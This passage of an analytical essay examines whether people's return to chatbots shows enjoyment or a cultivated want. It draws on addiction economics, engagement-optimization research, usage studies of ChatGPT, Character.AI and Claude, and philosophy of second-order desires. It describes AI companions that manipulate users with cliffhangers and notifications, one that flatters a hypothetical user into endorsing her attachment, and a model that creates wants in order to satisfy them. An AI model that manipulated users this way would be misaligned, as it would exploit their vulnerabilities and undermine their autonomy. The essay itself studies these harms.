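Bernheim and Rangel (2004), in *Addiction and Cue-Triggered Decision Processes*, assume instead that an addict's use is often a mistake, that experience makes people sensitive to cues that trigger the mistake, and that addicts know this and try to manage it. They explain in *From neuroscience to public policy* (2005) that the theory draws on Robinson and Berridge's distinction between wanting and liking. A fast mechanism in the brain learns to forecast pleasure from cues. With ordinary goods, experience keeps the forecast roughly accurate. Addictive drugs act on the mechanism directly, so it forecasts far more pleasure than the drug provides.

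In their model, a person in a "cold" mode chooses what they most prefer, and a person in a "hot" mode always takes the drug. Past use, chance encounters with cues, and a way of life that brings more cues, such as evenings in bars, all make the hot mode more likely. So preferences are stable in this theory too, but people sometimes act against them.

The two theories can explain the same events. Many American soldiers became addicted to heroin or opium in Vietnam, and most gave it up after returning home. In Becker and Murphy's model, the end of a stressful period lowers demand, and people who haven't built up too large a stock of past consumption return to abstinence. Bernheim and Rangel think it plausible that the veterans met fewer cues at home. Both changes would have come with the return home, so the episode can't be used to tell which theory is right.

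In Becker and Murphy's test, rational addicts who learn that the price will rise next year should cut down now, whereas short-sighted ones should wait. There is evidence that drug users do cut down in advance. But Bernheim and Rangel's addicts also plan ahead in the cold mode, so this evidence mainly counts against pure short-sightedness.

The theories differ more sharply on whether people want to restrict themselves. In Becker and Murphy's model, a person follows one consistent plan and gains nothing from having fewer options. Bernheim and Rangel point to addicts who check themselves into locked clinics or take a medicine that makes them sick if they drink. In 2000, 70% of American smokers wanted to quit completely and 41% stopped for at least a day trying to, but only 4.7% stayed off cigarettes for more than three months.

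Even a person's wish to restrict their own choices isn't conclusive. As Kőszegi and Rabin explain, someone may rationally keep sweets out of the house because resisting them is unpleasant, not because they would eat them by mistake. Someone else might be happier without sweets but never ask for them to be removed, because asking would mean admitting weakness.

Bernheim and Rangel's theory also has a gap when applied to chatbots. In the theory, people's forecasts of pleasure go wrong because drugs act on the forecasts directly, bypassing the pleasure itself. A conversation doesn't do this, so a user's forecasts ought to correct themselves after enough disappointing conversations. Bernheim and Rangel mention a debate over whether activities such as watching television or using the internet can be addictive, but their mechanism doesn't settle it.

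### When the observer caused the change

A chatbot company studies people whom its own product may have changed, whereas an economist who studies smokers didn't make them smoke. From the first message onward, the company has no record of how the same person would have behaved without the chatbot. Records from earlier users don't show uninfluenced behavior either if those users talked to another version that was influencing them too.

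The company also has a reason to interpret return as satisfaction, because if return is the goal, that reading means the product is doing well. *Long-term User Engagement Optimization through Model-agnostic Downstream Rewards Learning* shows how this reading can enter a system's design. The researchers found that people whose sessions lasted more than 20 minutes came back a median of about 2.7 hours sooner than people with shorter sessions. They built rewards on a chain that runs from deeper activity to longer sessions, faster return and retention. They acknowledge that the evidence is observational, and they sensibly favour saving and exploring over scrolling. Still, the chain counts a faster return as success whether or not the person enjoys it.

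Armstrong and Mindermann give the example of a system that shows people manipulative advertisements and concludes from their purchases that they really like the products. They also show that a system might gain from manipulating people even if it gives the favourable reading very little weight. Suppose that leaving a person alone is worth 10. Giving them a new want is worth 100 if the want reflects their real preferences, because it is easy to satisfy, and 6 if it doesn't. A system that puts the chance of a real preference at only 5% expects

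0.05 × 100 + 0.95 × 6 = 10.7,

so it creates the want. (The numbers are invented.) Its doubt gives the person little protection, because it can pick whichever want would pay best if it were real. This example concerns a system that tries to satisfy preferences. Training on return needs no such reasoning.

Unlike an outside economist, though, the company has a log of every message and notification its chatbot sent, so it can check whether someone's visits cluster after unfinished stories. Because a language model chooses words partly at random, one user will sometimes get a teaser when another in the same situation doesn't. If the company records the probabilities, it can use these random differences almost like a randomised experiment.

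This advantage weakens any claim that a system cannot know what it has done to its users. But while the log can show that a teaser caused an extra visit, it can't show whether the person enjoyed the visit or thought it worth making. The effect of a single accidental teaser is also weak evidence of what a month of them would do.

### Taking away the cues

If wanting depends on cues and liking doesn't, a developer can separate the two by removing the cues. For example, if the assistant stopped sending notifications and teasers after session 20, the wanting would disappear and the liking would stay the same.

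| After 20 sessions | First user | Second user |
|---|---|---|
| Liking | 4 | 12 |
| Wanting while the cues remain | 20 | 0 |
| Chance of return with cues | 0.70 | 0.70 |
| Chance of return without cues | 0.30 | 0.70 |

With a fall as large as the first user's, the test could work even on one person. To have an 80% chance of detecting it, the developer would need about

7.84 × (0.7 × 0.3 + 0.3 × 0.7) / 0.4² ≈ 21 days

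with the cues and as many without. That is much quicker than the two years it would take to detect a difference of ten percentage points in return.

Real cues are harder to remove. The woman who shut her phone in a drawer would presumably still have seen the phone after her companion's notifications stopped. If half the first user's wanting remained because of such cues, the chance of return would fall only to 0.50. Notifications are also reminders, so without them, people who enjoy the chatbot may come back less often because they forget. Some people also like cliffhangers, so removing cliffhangers would lower liking as well as wanting.

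If users return less often after the cues disappear, that is therefore only a reason to look further. Replacing the teaser with a plain reminder, at an hour the user picked in advance, would control for forgetting but not for the lost pleasure of a good cliffhanger. If users return as often as before, that is better evidence, because those particular cues probably weren't producing much of the use.

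### Holdouts and breaks

A randomised *holdout* supplies some of the missing record. Before releasing a feature, a company randomly picks a small share of users and withholds the feature from them for months. Their behaviour shows what similar people do without the feature, though not what any one exposed user would have done. The company has to pick them before they encounter the feature, because exposure would already have changed the comparison group.

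While the two groups use different products, a higher return rate in the exposed group may only mean that the new product is more attractive. To find out whether the people have changed, the company can later give everyone the same version. In the invented example, users of the plain assistant have a liking of 6 for it and return 40% of the time. If people with a wanting of 20 switched to it and kept all of that wanting, they would return 80% of the time, and the extra 40 percentage points would be an effect of their earlier exposure. Meta's week-long tests and Chai's 30-day experiment compared people who were still using different versions, so they can't show lasting change of this kind.

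A holdout can show that the system changed its users, but a lasting change isn't necessarily bad. People might have acquired a taste for conversation that they enjoy and value. The company would have to remove the cues within both groups to see how much of the change depends on them.

A third test is a break from use, which works on people who are already attached. If their use comes back at once when they are free to return, the break has not weakened whatever was driving it. If their use stays lower, past use was probably helping to keep it high. Researchers can't tell from either result whether the use was a mistake, so they also need other evidence.

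### The digital addiction experiment

The best example of such a combination comes from social media. For *Digital Addiction* (2021), Allcott, Gentzkow and Song recruited about 2,000 American adults through Facebook and Instagram ads. Participants installed an app that recorded their time on Facebook, Instagram, Twitter, Snapchat, YouTube and web browsers. The researchers randomly assigned two treatments, each independently of the other.

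The first was a temporary bonus of $2.50 for each hour by which people reduced their use over three weeks. They used these apps 56 minutes a day less than the control group, a reduction of 39%. After the payments stopped, the difference was still 19 minutes a day over the next three weeks and 12 minutes over the three after that. Reducing use had made people use the apps less later, as we would expect from a habit, whereas sensitized wanting that survived the break should have brought use back to its old level. This is weak evidence against sensitization, however, because people only cut down and presumably still met their usual cues.

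The bonus also provided a version of Becker and Murphy's test, because participants learned about it three weeks before it began. A forward-looking user should have started cutting down immediately, so that the habit would be weaker when each hour became costly. The response was about 12% of what the economists' model predicts for such a user, and may have been zero. Yet participants correctly predicted that their use would stay lower after the payments ended. They knew about the habit but mostly didn't act on that knowledge, which is hard to reconcile with a strict theory of rational addiction.

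The second treatment let people set daily time limits for each app, which took effect the next day and in most cases couldn't be overridden immediately. Without being paid to, 78% set limits that restricted their use and kept using the limits into the final weeks. Use fell by 22 minutes a day, or 16%, over 12 weeks. On average, people were willing to give up $4.20 for three weeks of access to the limits.

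Allcott and colleagues then fitted a model that combines habits with *self-control problems*, meaning that people use more than they would have chosen in advance. The 22-minute effect of the limits leaves out most of the long-run role of habit, since extra use today also raises use tomorrow. When the model includes that role, self-control problems account for 48 minutes a day, or 31% of use. In *Digital addiction* (2026), a later policy brief, Allcott, Gentzkow and Song report that this amount was under 10 minutes for 22% of participants and over 100 minutes for 13%.

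The 31% is less certain than the measured changes in use, because it depends on assumptions such as how quickly habits fade. The participants were volunteers in the first year of the pandemic, and the surveys guided them through setting limits that matched their ideal screen time. Just offering the limits would probably have had a smaller effect. But weighting the sample to look more like the American population increased the estimate.

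The experiment measured a gap between what people did and what they would have chosen in advance, which is closer to a gap between wanting and valuing. It did not measure wanting and liking separately. To call the gap a problem, the economists had to assume that the advance choice should take priority over the later behavior, which is a normative assumption of the kind Armstrong and Mindermann describe. This assumption seems reasonable for someone who sets a limit on Monday and regrets Tuesday's scrolling, but it doesn't come from the data on use.

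People who overuse a product may still be better off with it than without it. Allcott and colleagues estimate that self-control problems cost the average user $4.62 over three weeks, but they stress that the same person may also get substantial value from social media. Most real users are probably a mix of the two hypothetical ones.

The economists suggest in the policy brief a way to tell an addictive feature from one that is merely engaging. Both increase use, but people choosing in advance would rather not have the addictive one. A companion app could apply this by asking users each afternoon whether they want teasers that evening. The first user might turn them off and the second leave them on, even though their visits were identical. But a want that has grown strong enough may influence the afternoon's choice too, and then the developer would have to ask whether users endorse the want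 itself.

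## What usage logs show when return and satisfaction diverge

A company can't tell from visit records alone whether a user enjoys a chatbot or has only come to want it. But many companies also ask some users how satisfied they are, and can use both kinds of data to look for people who come back more often while enjoying it less.

### Measuring the gap

The simplest measure is the change in how often a user returns minus the change in how satisfied they are:

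D = (R₂ − R₁) / s_R − (S₂ − S₁) / s_S.

R₁ and R₂ are the shares of days on which the user opened the app in an early month and a later month, and S₁ and S₂ are the user's average satisfaction ratings in those months. Return and satisfaction have different units, so the formula divides the change in each measure by that measure's standard deviation across users in the early month (s_R or s_S).

The two invented users have identical records, and each one's chance of returning rose from 50% to 70%. The first user's liking for the assistant fell from 8 to 4, while the second's rose from 8 to 12. If s_R is 0.2 and s_S is 4, D is 1 − (−1) = 2 for the first user and 1 − 1 = 0 for the second.

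To run this on real logs, a company needs accounts that stay the same for months, the date of every visit, and two sets of ratings from the same people. It could pick new users at random and ask them how much they enjoyed the conversation after a few sessions in their first month, and again in their third month.

One person's score, D, would be noisy. If each of the four averages is typically off by 0.3 standard units, D is off by about √(4 × 0.3²) = 0.6, and about one user in 20 would score above 1 without any real change. Enjoyment also fades with most new products, which raises D for everyone. The company should therefore compare average scores between randomly assigned versions, or against a holdout group, instead of labelling individuals as hooked.

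A single number can also describe very different people, as these invented cases show.

| User | Change in return | Change in satisfaction | D |
|---|---|---|---|
| Comes back more and enjoys it less | +1 | −1 | 2 |
| Uses tax software as the deadline approaches | +1.5 | −0.5 | 2 |
| Is disappointed and drifting away | −1 | −3 | 2 |

Reporting the changes in return and satisfaction alongside D helps identify disappointed users, whose visits fell. The month-long trial also separated wanting from liking in its four patterns, but it recorded only the direction of each change. For people who already open the app every day, the share of active days can't rise, so return has to be measured with a different count, such as sessions per day.

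### Missing and misleading ratings

Few users rate anything, and those who do may be unusually happy or unusually annoyed. A company can check for this by asking a random sample of users for ratings and paying some of them, chosen at random, to answer. If the paid group answers much more often and gives different ratings, the unpaid ratings are probably biased.

Low response also makes the measure expensive. If D has a standard deviation of 1.2, an 80% chance of detecting a difference of 0.1 between two versions requires

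2 × 7.84 × 1.2² / 0.1² ≈ 2,260

people per version who answered both surveys. If 2% of users do, that means about 113,000 users per version, which is easy for ChatGPT and hopeless for a small app.

Dissatisfied users often leave before the second survey, which raises the average satisfaction score but can also make the remaining users look hooked. Those who stay with a product they dislike must have some other reason, such as a subscription they have already paid for, and the logs will show them returning without enjoyment. To correct for this, the company can email a random sample of the people who left and include their answers in the average.

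The assistant may influence the ratings too. In Cheng and colleagues' experiments, people gave higher ratings to a chatbot that took their side, so a chatbot that became more agreeable could lower D without becoming less habit-forming. One check is to send the survey hours later, outside the chat, and to include the same short sample conversation both times. If users rate the sample higher in the third month, their standards have probably shifted.

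Tax software is a different problem, because people return to it out of need and with good reason. It helps to ask users whether the visit was worth their time, and to check whether they stop when the task is done. With chatbots, it is hard to tell need from companionship. *She's Like a Person but Better* (Manoli, Pauketat and colleagues, 2025) reports a survey of 204 people who used ChatGPT or Replika for more than three hours a week, and interviews with 30. Some used Replika as a writing assistant and ChatGPT as an emotional confidant. A company would therefore have to sort conversations by purpose rather than sort users by product.

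### Longer sessions that are worth less

Because ratings are scarce, theorists have asked how much a company can learn from behaviour. In *The Challenge of Understanding What Users Want*, Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan model a person scrolling through a feed. The person's reflective side gets value from the items until it has had enough. The impulsive side reacts to each item, and when one appeals to it, the person continues to the next one even if the reflective side would rather leave. The researchers call this appeal *moreishness*, the quality that makes people eat one more potato chip.

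Let *q* be the chance after each item that the reflective side still wants more, and *p* the chance that an item hooks the impulsive side. An item is worth *v* while the reflective side is interested, and every item costs *W*, the value of whatever else the person could be doing. (This *W* has nothing to do with wanting.) On average,

session length = 1/(1 − q) + p/(1 − p)

value to the user = (v − W)/(1 − q) − pW/(1 − p).

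The first term on each line covers the items the person wanted to see, and the second covers the items they saw because they couldn't stop. With v = 2 and W = 1, the model gives these results.

| Feed | q | p | Items per session | Value to the user |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 0.8 | 0 | 5 | 5 |
| Holds interest for longer | 8/9 | 0 | 9 | 9 |
| More moreish | 0.8 | 0.8 | 9 | 1 |
| More moreish still | 0.8 | 0.85 | 0 | 0 |

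A company that sees sessions grow from five items to nine can't tell whether the user's benefit has nearly doubled or almost vanished. If it keeps making the feed more moreish, sessions lengthen until visiting is no longer worthwhile and the user quits "cold turkey". This can happen even if the company only wants to make users happy and takes long sessions as a sign that they are.

Sessions get longer when a system is moreish, but also when people need more time to get what they came for, as with a series of instructional videos where one short video would have done. A chatbot that spreads an answer over ten messages would have the same effect.

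Kleinberg and colleagues suggest using a few surveys to tell which situation a company is in. If people are more satisfied after longer sessions, session length is probably a good sign. If satisfaction rises with session length and then falls, the content is probably valuable but hard to stop. Longer sessions combined with fewer visitors are another warning sign.

That last test works because, in the model, the reflective side decides whether to visit. *The Burden of Interactive Alignment with Inconsistent Preferences* (2025) divides the decisions in the same way, leaving only the length of a session to impulse. With sensitized wanting, impulse can also drive the decision to visit, since a cue can make someone open the app. Kleinberg and colleagues acknowledge that moreishness omits one part of addiction, the way past use changes what a person gets from later use.

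### Treating return as a sign of value

If people choose to visit on reflection, return should reveal what they value better than session length does. Agarwal, Usunier and colleagues (2024), in *System-2 Recommenders*, build on this idea but let impulse affect return as well. ("System 2" is their name for the reflective side.) In their model every visit temporarily raises the rate of further visits. At a time τ after a visit, the boost is

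a₁b₁e^(−b₁τ) + a₂b₂e^(−b₂τ).

Here a₁ reflects how moreish the session was, a₂ reflects how useful it was, and b₁ and b₂ set how quickly each effect fades. The crucial assumption is that the impulsive effect fades faster, because people get bored with content that does nothing else for them. In most of the paper's simulations, b₁ is 4 and b₂ is 1. If time is measured in days, the impulsive effect halves in about 4 hours and the useful one in about 17.

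The researchers prove that, under their assumptions, enough visit records determine all these numbers and so reveal what a user finds useful. This is consistent with Armstrong and Mindermann's proof that behaviour alone can't reveal preferences, because the result depends on an assumption about people. The records can be used to separate a pull that fades quickly from one that fades slowly, but no amount of visit data could confirm the assumption that the slow pull represents value.

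Sensitized wanting can last for months, which would make that assumption false. Suppose a companion's unfinished stories keep drawing someone back for weeks, while the pleasure of each conversation is gone by the next morning. The model would classify the lasting pull as usefulness and recommend more unfinished stories. Agarwal and colleagues state that they do not model long-term addictive behaviour. They also found that their estimates of a user's tastes became very poor when the two effects faded at the same rate. If wanting lasted longer than usefulness, the estimates could be precise but have the two effects swapped, which would be harder to notice.

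The proof also assumes that what a user sees doesn't depend on when they visited before. A companion that remembers past visits breaks this assumption if, for example, it asks where the user was last night. The method needs a lot of data. One test used about a million visits by a single simulated person, which would take over 900 years at three visits a day, so a company would have to pool data from similar users.

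The approach looks promising for ordinary impulse. When a simulated user's impulsive and reflective tastes conflicted slightly, choosing items for engagement delivered little more than half the possible utility, while choosing them for estimated usefulness delivered nearly all of it. The simulated users behaved as the model assumes, but Chai's experiment gives some support from real people. Avoiding answers that users wanted rewritten raised retention more than prolonging conversations did. Return may therefore be a fair guide to value for most people but a bad one for a sensitized minority.

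### Adding wanting to the model

To cope with sensitization, the model would need a pull that grows with use. *Learning to Suggest Breaks* (2022) shows how to include a changing state of this general type. It models return with a hidden level of interest that use depletes, so that good recommendations don't make visits increase forever. Wanting could be a hidden level that use builds up instead:

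W_new = (1 − δ) · W + g · x.

In this equation, *W* again stands for wanting, and *x* is 1 if the session contained a teaser or another suspect behaviour and 0 otherwise. *g* is the amount of wanting such a session adds, and δ is the share of wanting that fades between sessions. The rate of visits would gain a term, κ · C · W, where *C* is 1 just after a cue such as a notification and 0 otherwise, and κ sets the strength of the effect.

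Notifications help separate wanting from usefulness, because usefulness should also bring people back when they haven't been notified. The company would have to send some notifications at random moments, since otherwise it would tend to send them when people were about to visit anyway. The model would also need satisfaction ratings, which should depend on the quality of the conversations but not on *W*. Without ratings, a growing response to notifications might only mean that the user has learned that a good conversation follows. A sensible first test would be to fit the model to data from simulated users whose wanting is known.

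### Heavy users of ChatGPT

OpenAI has many of the logs such a model would need. *Investigating Affective Use and Emotional Well-being on ChatGPT* (Phang, Lampe et al., 2025), a joint project with the MIT Media Lab, used some of them to study emotional conversations in voice mode. A language model checked more than 3 million conversations for signs such as loneliness, affection and pet names, so that no person had to read them.

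The researchers compared a random sample of voice users with heavy users, meaning anyone who ranked among the top 1,000 by voice messages on at least one day. Heavy users showed more of every emotional sign. But even among about 6,000 heavy users who spoke mainly English, most showed most signs rarely or never. Only the top tenth showed the signs regularly, and a few people showed them in more than half of their conversations.

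Over three months, emotional signs mostly became less common or stayed level, but they increased in a small group of users. That increase fits the theory's prediction of a vulnerable minority. Divorces and bereavements could also explain it, and Phang and colleagues say they can't tell whether the chatbot or events in people's lives were responsible. Some of the decline may come from how they chose the sample, because people entered it on a day of extreme use, and more ordinary days usually follow.

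OpenAI also surveyed users in November 2024 and received 4,076 replies, 1,743 of them from heavy users. The heavy users were slightly more likely to consider ChatGPT a friend and to be upset by changes in its voice or personality. But people chose whether to reply, and the survey appeared only on the website, although voice mode was at first available only on phones. The researchers could compare answers with conversations for only about 400 people. They ran the survey only once, so they couldn't measure changes in satisfaction.

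The project's other half was the four-week trial that Fang and colleagues report in full. Of 2,539 people recruited, 981 finished. The researchers randomly assigned each person a mode (text, a neutral voice or an engaging voice) and a type of conversation (personal, practical or with no set topic). Participants had to use ChatGPT for at least five minutes a day. Most did little more than that, but a few used it far more. The heaviest users ended the month with more emotional dependence, more problematic use and less contact with other people.

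This link doesn't show that heavy use causes dependence, because how long people talked was not randomly assigned. Those who socialised less at the start went on to use ChatGPT slightly more. The link is also modest, at least for social contact. Time spent had a correlation of −0.217 with the change in contact, so it accounts for about 5% of the variation.

The trial assigned the voices at random, so it provides stronger evidence about their effects. At equal usage time, people with either voice reported less loneliness, dependence and problematic use than people with text. But a voice may change how long someone talks, in which case comparing people at equal usage time partly undoes the random assignment. The trial first measured dependence at the end of the first week, so it missed any earlier rise. It also had no group without AI.

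The most common combination among the heaviest tenth of users was the engaging voice with no set topic, which is a more relevant clue. A company might get the same result by making its product more pleasant or by making people want it more. The trial recorded both minutes of use and how people felt after each day's session, so a researcher with the data could calculate a rough D for each voice.

### Donated chats from Character.AI

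Outside researchers rarely see a company's logs, but they can ask users to donate their own. In *Interaction with AI Companions and Psychological Well-being*, Zhang, Zhao and colleagues (2025) surveyed 1,131 American adults who used Character.AI, 237 of whom also donated chats containing a total of 464,687 messages. The study appeared in *Nature Human Behaviour* in 2026.

Only 11.8% of participants chose companionship as their main reason for using chatbots, but 51% described their chatbot in words such as "friend" or "partner". People who chose companionship reported lower well-being than the rest. More intense use was associated with higher well-being overall, but the link between companionship and lower well-being was stronger among intense users.

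The coefficients behind that last result suggest that heavy companionship users were about as well off as light ones. Among people with other purposes, each additional unit of intensity was associated with 0.30 more well-being. Among companionship users, the figure was 0.30 − 0.31 = −0.01, or essentially zero. They lacked the advantage associated with heavy use in everyone else. This pattern was clear in only one of the study's three measures of companionship.

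In the regression from the study that Stanford University (2026) reported, more intense use was linked to higher well-being, and the link was stronger for people with smaller social networks. Stanford reported the opposite, that intense use went with poor well-being among people with few social ties. The study did find that people with fewer ties were more likely to seek companionship, but this didn't appear to make up for the lower well-being that went with having few ties.

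The intensity score isn't a good measure of return, because only one of its seven questions asks how much time people spend chatting. Others ask whether they would be sorry to lose the chatbots or are proud of using them, which is closer to liking or attachment. The donated chats came from people who disclosed more about themselves and had lower well-being than other participants, according to the study's supplement, *Interaction with AI companions and psychological well-being*. The statistical correction for who donated used age, gender, relationship status and time on the app, but not self-disclosure or well-being.

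Participants answered the survey only once, so the study can't show whether using companion chatbots lowers well-being or unhappy people seek them out. Zhang and colleagues acknowledge this, but the headline of Stanford HAI's *AI Companions May Worsen Loneliness for Vulnerable Users, Stanford Study Finds* (2026) suggests that the chatbots are the cause.

People who had used Character.AI for longer used it more intensely, but their well-being was not clearly different. This looks a little like divergence, and the researchers suggest that use may lead to more use. But the survey included only people who had used the app for more than a month, and half had used it for over a year. Many light users had probably quit by then, so the remaining long-term users would average heavier use even if nobody's use had grown.

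## Whether users' reflection can expose a created want

A user may not enjoy a conversation much and still be glad to feel drawn to it. Enjoyment ratings miss this, so a developer could also ask users whether they want to have that want. A user who says no is disowning the want, much as a smoker may disown a craving. It is less clear how much a yes shows if the chatbot helped to produce that answer.

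Three hypothetical people open the same companion app at eleven every night. The app's unfinished stories have strengthened their urge to open it, so each has a cultivated want.

Maya resents her habit of using an AI companion app. She has deleted the app twice and reinstalled it both times. Tom, who has just moved to a new city, knows that the app leaves stories unfinished and has talked the habit over with his sister. He is glad that something gets him to sit down and talk in the evening. Ruth says she is glad too, but for months her companion has been telling her that missing it shows how deeply she can love, and that people who worry about AI companions have never been understood. She believed neither claim before she installed the app.

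### Frankfurt's addicts

A *second-order desire* is a desire about one's own desires. The philosopher Harry Frankfurt built an account of free will on this idea in *Freedom of the Will and the Concept of a Person* (1971). His unwilling addict wants the drug but also wants to resist it, and he sides with the desire to resist, so the craving moves him against his will. Rostbøll points out that this man does want the drug, since otherwise he wouldn't be an addict, but he doesn't want to want it.

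The willing addict has the same craving and approves of it. According to the summary *Frankfurt's Theory*, he would do whatever was necessary to regain the desire if it ever faded. Frankfurt also describes a "wanton" addict, who has no view about which of his desires he should act on.

A survey based on this idea would need careful wording, because people can want to have a desire without wanting to act on it. Frankfurt imagines a doctor who would like to crave a drug, to understand his patients better, but has no wish to take it. A novelist writing about companion apps might likewise enjoy feeling their pull and never want to give in to it. The survey should therefore ask whether users want the pull to decide how they spend their evenings.

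Maya would answer no, and Tom and Ruth would answer yes. The question distinguishes Maya from Tom even if their visits are identical, which choice data alone could not do, but it doesn't distinguish Tom from Ruth. A user who has never thought about the matter, like the wanton, may answer without reflecting.

A company that tracked the answers could also mistake a change in users' opinions for a weaker pull. Suppose 100 of 1,000 users resent the pull, and a new version of the chatbot persuades 50 of them not to. The share who object falls from 10% to 5%, although nobody feels the pull any less.

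### Watson's objection

Watson (1975) argued in *Free Agency* that a second-order desire, a desire about desires, has no special authority. It is one more desire, so adding it to a conflict is "just to increase the number of contenders". People can be as indifferent to their second-order desires as the wanton is to his cravings. A third-order desire wouldn't help, because the same objection applies to it.

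Frankfurt anticipated this and replied that a person can end the series by committing decisively to one desire, after which no further question remains. Watson found this arbitrary because it doesn't explain why the commitment should count as the person's own. Frankfurt later proposed that it is enough for a person to be satisfied with their desires, meaning they have no inclination to change them. That does end the series, but the condition is easy to meet here. Ruth is satisfied, and a company that wanted her to keep coming back would gladly produce more of the same satisfaction.

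Watson's own view starts with what a person thinks is worth doing. He suggests that our values are the principles and ends we would describe, in a cool moment and without deceiving ourselves, as making up a good and defensible life. In practice, people mostly ask which course of action is best, and only then, if at all, which of their desires should win. For a chatbot user, the better question would be whether an hour with the companion is a good use of tonight. Judging what is worth doing in this way is close to *valuing* as defined at the start.

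Maya's "no" is also not conclusive evidence of what she values. Watson points out that upbringing can leave people with attitudes that feel like values but aren't. Someone may see no reason to stay married and still recoil from divorce because they learned to as a child. If Maya resents her companion only because her friends find AI partners pathetic, her answer is better evidence of their views than of her values.

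Tom's yes, on the other hand, isn't necessarily suspect just because an appetite prompted it. Some activities are worth doing only because we have an appetite for them. If we never felt hungry, dinner would be just a way of taking in nutrients, and most of us would think we had lost something. Tom may value his evening conversations partly because he looks forward to them.

### Wanting to want it, with full knowledge

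David Lewis defended a view on which Ruth could endorse her want and be wrong. In *Dispositional theories of value*, Lewis (1999) argues that something is a value if and only if we would be disposed to value it under ideal conditions. To value a thing, he says, is to desire to desire it. The ideal conditions are the fullest possible imaginative acquaintance with the thing, a vivid and accurate sense of what it would be like. His example is again an addict, a thoughtful one who desires his high and hates himself for desiring it.

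Ruth now wants to want her companion. But she may never have properly imagined a year in which she spent those evenings with friends. If she imagined it and then no longer wanted to want the companion, her present endorsement would be a mistake.

Nobody fully knows two different lives, though, and Ruth will find it much easier to picture the one she is living. She might even ask the companion to describe the other one.

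Months of conversation may also have changed what Ruth would value even if she imagined everything perfectly. Lewis sees a general version of this problem, though he wasn't thinking of products that can alter our dispositions. He admits that his theory "comes too close for comfort" to implying that different things would be valuable if we had different dispositions.

### Whether it matters how the desire arose

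Most people probably feel at first that Ruth's yes counts for less because of where it came from. Some philosophers have turned this reaction into a theory. Alfred Mele's *Autonomous Agents* (1995) describes two professors. Ann works extremely hard because over many years she has come to think philosophy worth the effort. Beth was more easy-going until her dean hired brainwashers, who secretly gave her Ann's values overnight. Beth now endorses her devotion as fully as Ann does.

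A test of only the two women's present desires cannot distinguish between them, yet something has plainly gone wrong in Beth's case. Mele argues that the brainwashers bypassed her ability to assess and control her own values. Tom and Ruth may be in a similar position. Asking about second-order desires gives a developer more data than counting visits, but two people can give the same answers for different reasons.

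John Christman's *Autonomy and Personal History* (1991) offers a condition that a survey could come closer to using. On this condition, a desire is a person's own if they did not resist its development while attending to the process, or would not have resisted had they attended to it. Their reflection must also be reasonably free of self-deception and of anything that inhibits it. *Disputing Autonomy* (2008) classes Christman's and Mele's approaches as "procedural" and contrasts them with Frankfurt's purely structural one.

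Outside influences have shaped every desire we have. Tom may like talking because he grew up in a noisy family, and Maya may have got the idea of quitting from a podcast. If outside influence disqualified a desire, it would disqualify all of them. A historical theory therefore has to distinguish acceptable from unacceptable influence, and conversation is hard to classify.

Mele's brainwashers bypassed Beth's thinking, whereas Ruth's companion gave her reasons, and she thought about them. The reasons were bad and mixed with a lot of flattery, but people also acquire good values from charming friends with bad arguments. Christman's condition is also hard to apply. Before she installed the app, Ruth would probably have resisted the change had she foreseen it, but today she wouldn't. To decide which reaction counts, we need to know whether the chatbot has impaired her reflection, which is what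 the test was supposed to find out.

A want with a bad origin may still be worth having. A child whose parents force her to practise the piano may grow up to love it. Scanlon notes that a desire we did not adopt freely might still be truly part of us because of its role in our lives or its relation to our other desires. The history of Ruth's want is a good reason to trust her endorsement of it less, but it doesn't prove that she would be better off without the want.

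Jon Elster's *Sour Grapes* (1983) describes one way an endorsement can go wrong without persuasion. In the fable, a fox that can't reach some grapes decides that they are sour. Elster calls this an *adaptive preference*, a desire that has adjusted, without the person noticing, to what is available. He distinguishes it from deliberately learning to like what one has.

Suppose Ruth's companion had never mentioned love or understanding. Her friends might simply have stopped inviting her out because she was always busy, and she might then have concluded that friends are tiring. She would sincerely say that she prefers the companion. A better test than asking her would be to make her friends' company available again, for example by having a friend invite her to dinner every week for a month, and see whether her preference changes. This is slow, and it can't prove much if her preference stays the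 same, because her friends may really be tiring.

### What users told Claude

In real conversations, some people resemble Maya and others resemble Ruth. For *Who's in Charge?*, Sharma, McCain and colleagues examined 1.5 million consumer conversations with Claude from one week in December 2025. This sample was separate from the conversations with thumbs ratings, but they again looked for risks to users' beliefs, value judgements and actions, which they call *disempowerment potential*.

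One language model removed conversations where this was hardly possible, such as purely technical ones. Another rated the rest on a four-level scale from "none" to "severe". On a test set, more than 95% of its ratings fell within one level of a human's, which is a loose standard when there are only four levels. The first model also removed roughly a tenth of the moderate and severe cases. Anthropic, which develops Claude, gives these rates for the severe level in its summary of the study.

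| What the conversation showed at the severe level | Roughly one conversation in |
|---|---|
| Potential to distort the user's picture of reality | 1,300 |
| Potential to replace the user's value judgements | 2,100 |
| Potential to take over the user's actions | 6,000 |
| A vulnerable user | 300 |
| Emotional attachment to Claude | 1,200 |
| Reliance or dependency | 2,500 |
| Treating Claude as an authority | 3,900 |

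These are shares of conversations, not of people, and someone who depends on a chatbot probably has many more conversations than someone who doesn't. The risk also varied by subject, with at least moderate potential in about 8% of conversations about relationships and lifestyle and under 1% of those about software.

Maya's pattern appears among the users with severe reliance. Some kept returning compulsively after saying they meant to act on their own. Others dismissed the alternatives. One said therapy "never fixed it for six years", which may be an accurate report or an adaptive preference, and it's impossible to tell which from a transcript.

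Ruth's pattern is harder to find. About 720 conversations (0.048%) showed signs that the user had adopted a distorted belief, and most of these users expressed continued belief, not regret. Another 270 or so (0.018%) showed signs that users had acted against their own values.

Sharma and colleagues found no case in this sample where a user's value judgements had demonstrably changed for the worse. But they could detect such a change only if the user recognised it and mentioned it in the same conversation. Someone who had come to share Claude's judgement and was content with it would go undetected. The researchers make this point themselves, and compare such users to people who lose themselves in a relationship and realise it years later.

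The ratings have a similar limitation. Anthropic describes a gap between how users see these conversations in the moment and how they experience them afterwards. But no one in the study was asked to rate the same conversation twice, so the high ratings and the regretful low ones came from different conversations. It would be very useful to know how many of the people who pressed thumbs-up would take it back a month later, but these data can't show that.

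Users in the study mostly asked for what Claude gave them, with questions such as "am I wrong" and "what should I do". An account that looks for a brainwasher who overrides the person's will would therefore overlook most of these cases.

None of this measures cultivated wanting, since a false belief about a partner is different from a craving for a chatbot. But the study does make Ruth more plausible, because it found people who had apparently adopted a view with a chatbot's help and kept defending it.

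### Four ways to ask

If a developer can't trust what users endorse inside the app, the developer might ask them at another time or have someone else ask. The table shows how the three invented users might answer when asked whether they want this pull in their lives. The answers are guesses, meant only to show where the methods differ.

| How the user is asked | Maya | Tom | Ruth |
|---|---|---|---|
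| In the app, now | No | Yes | Yes |
| Before first use | No | Unsure | No |
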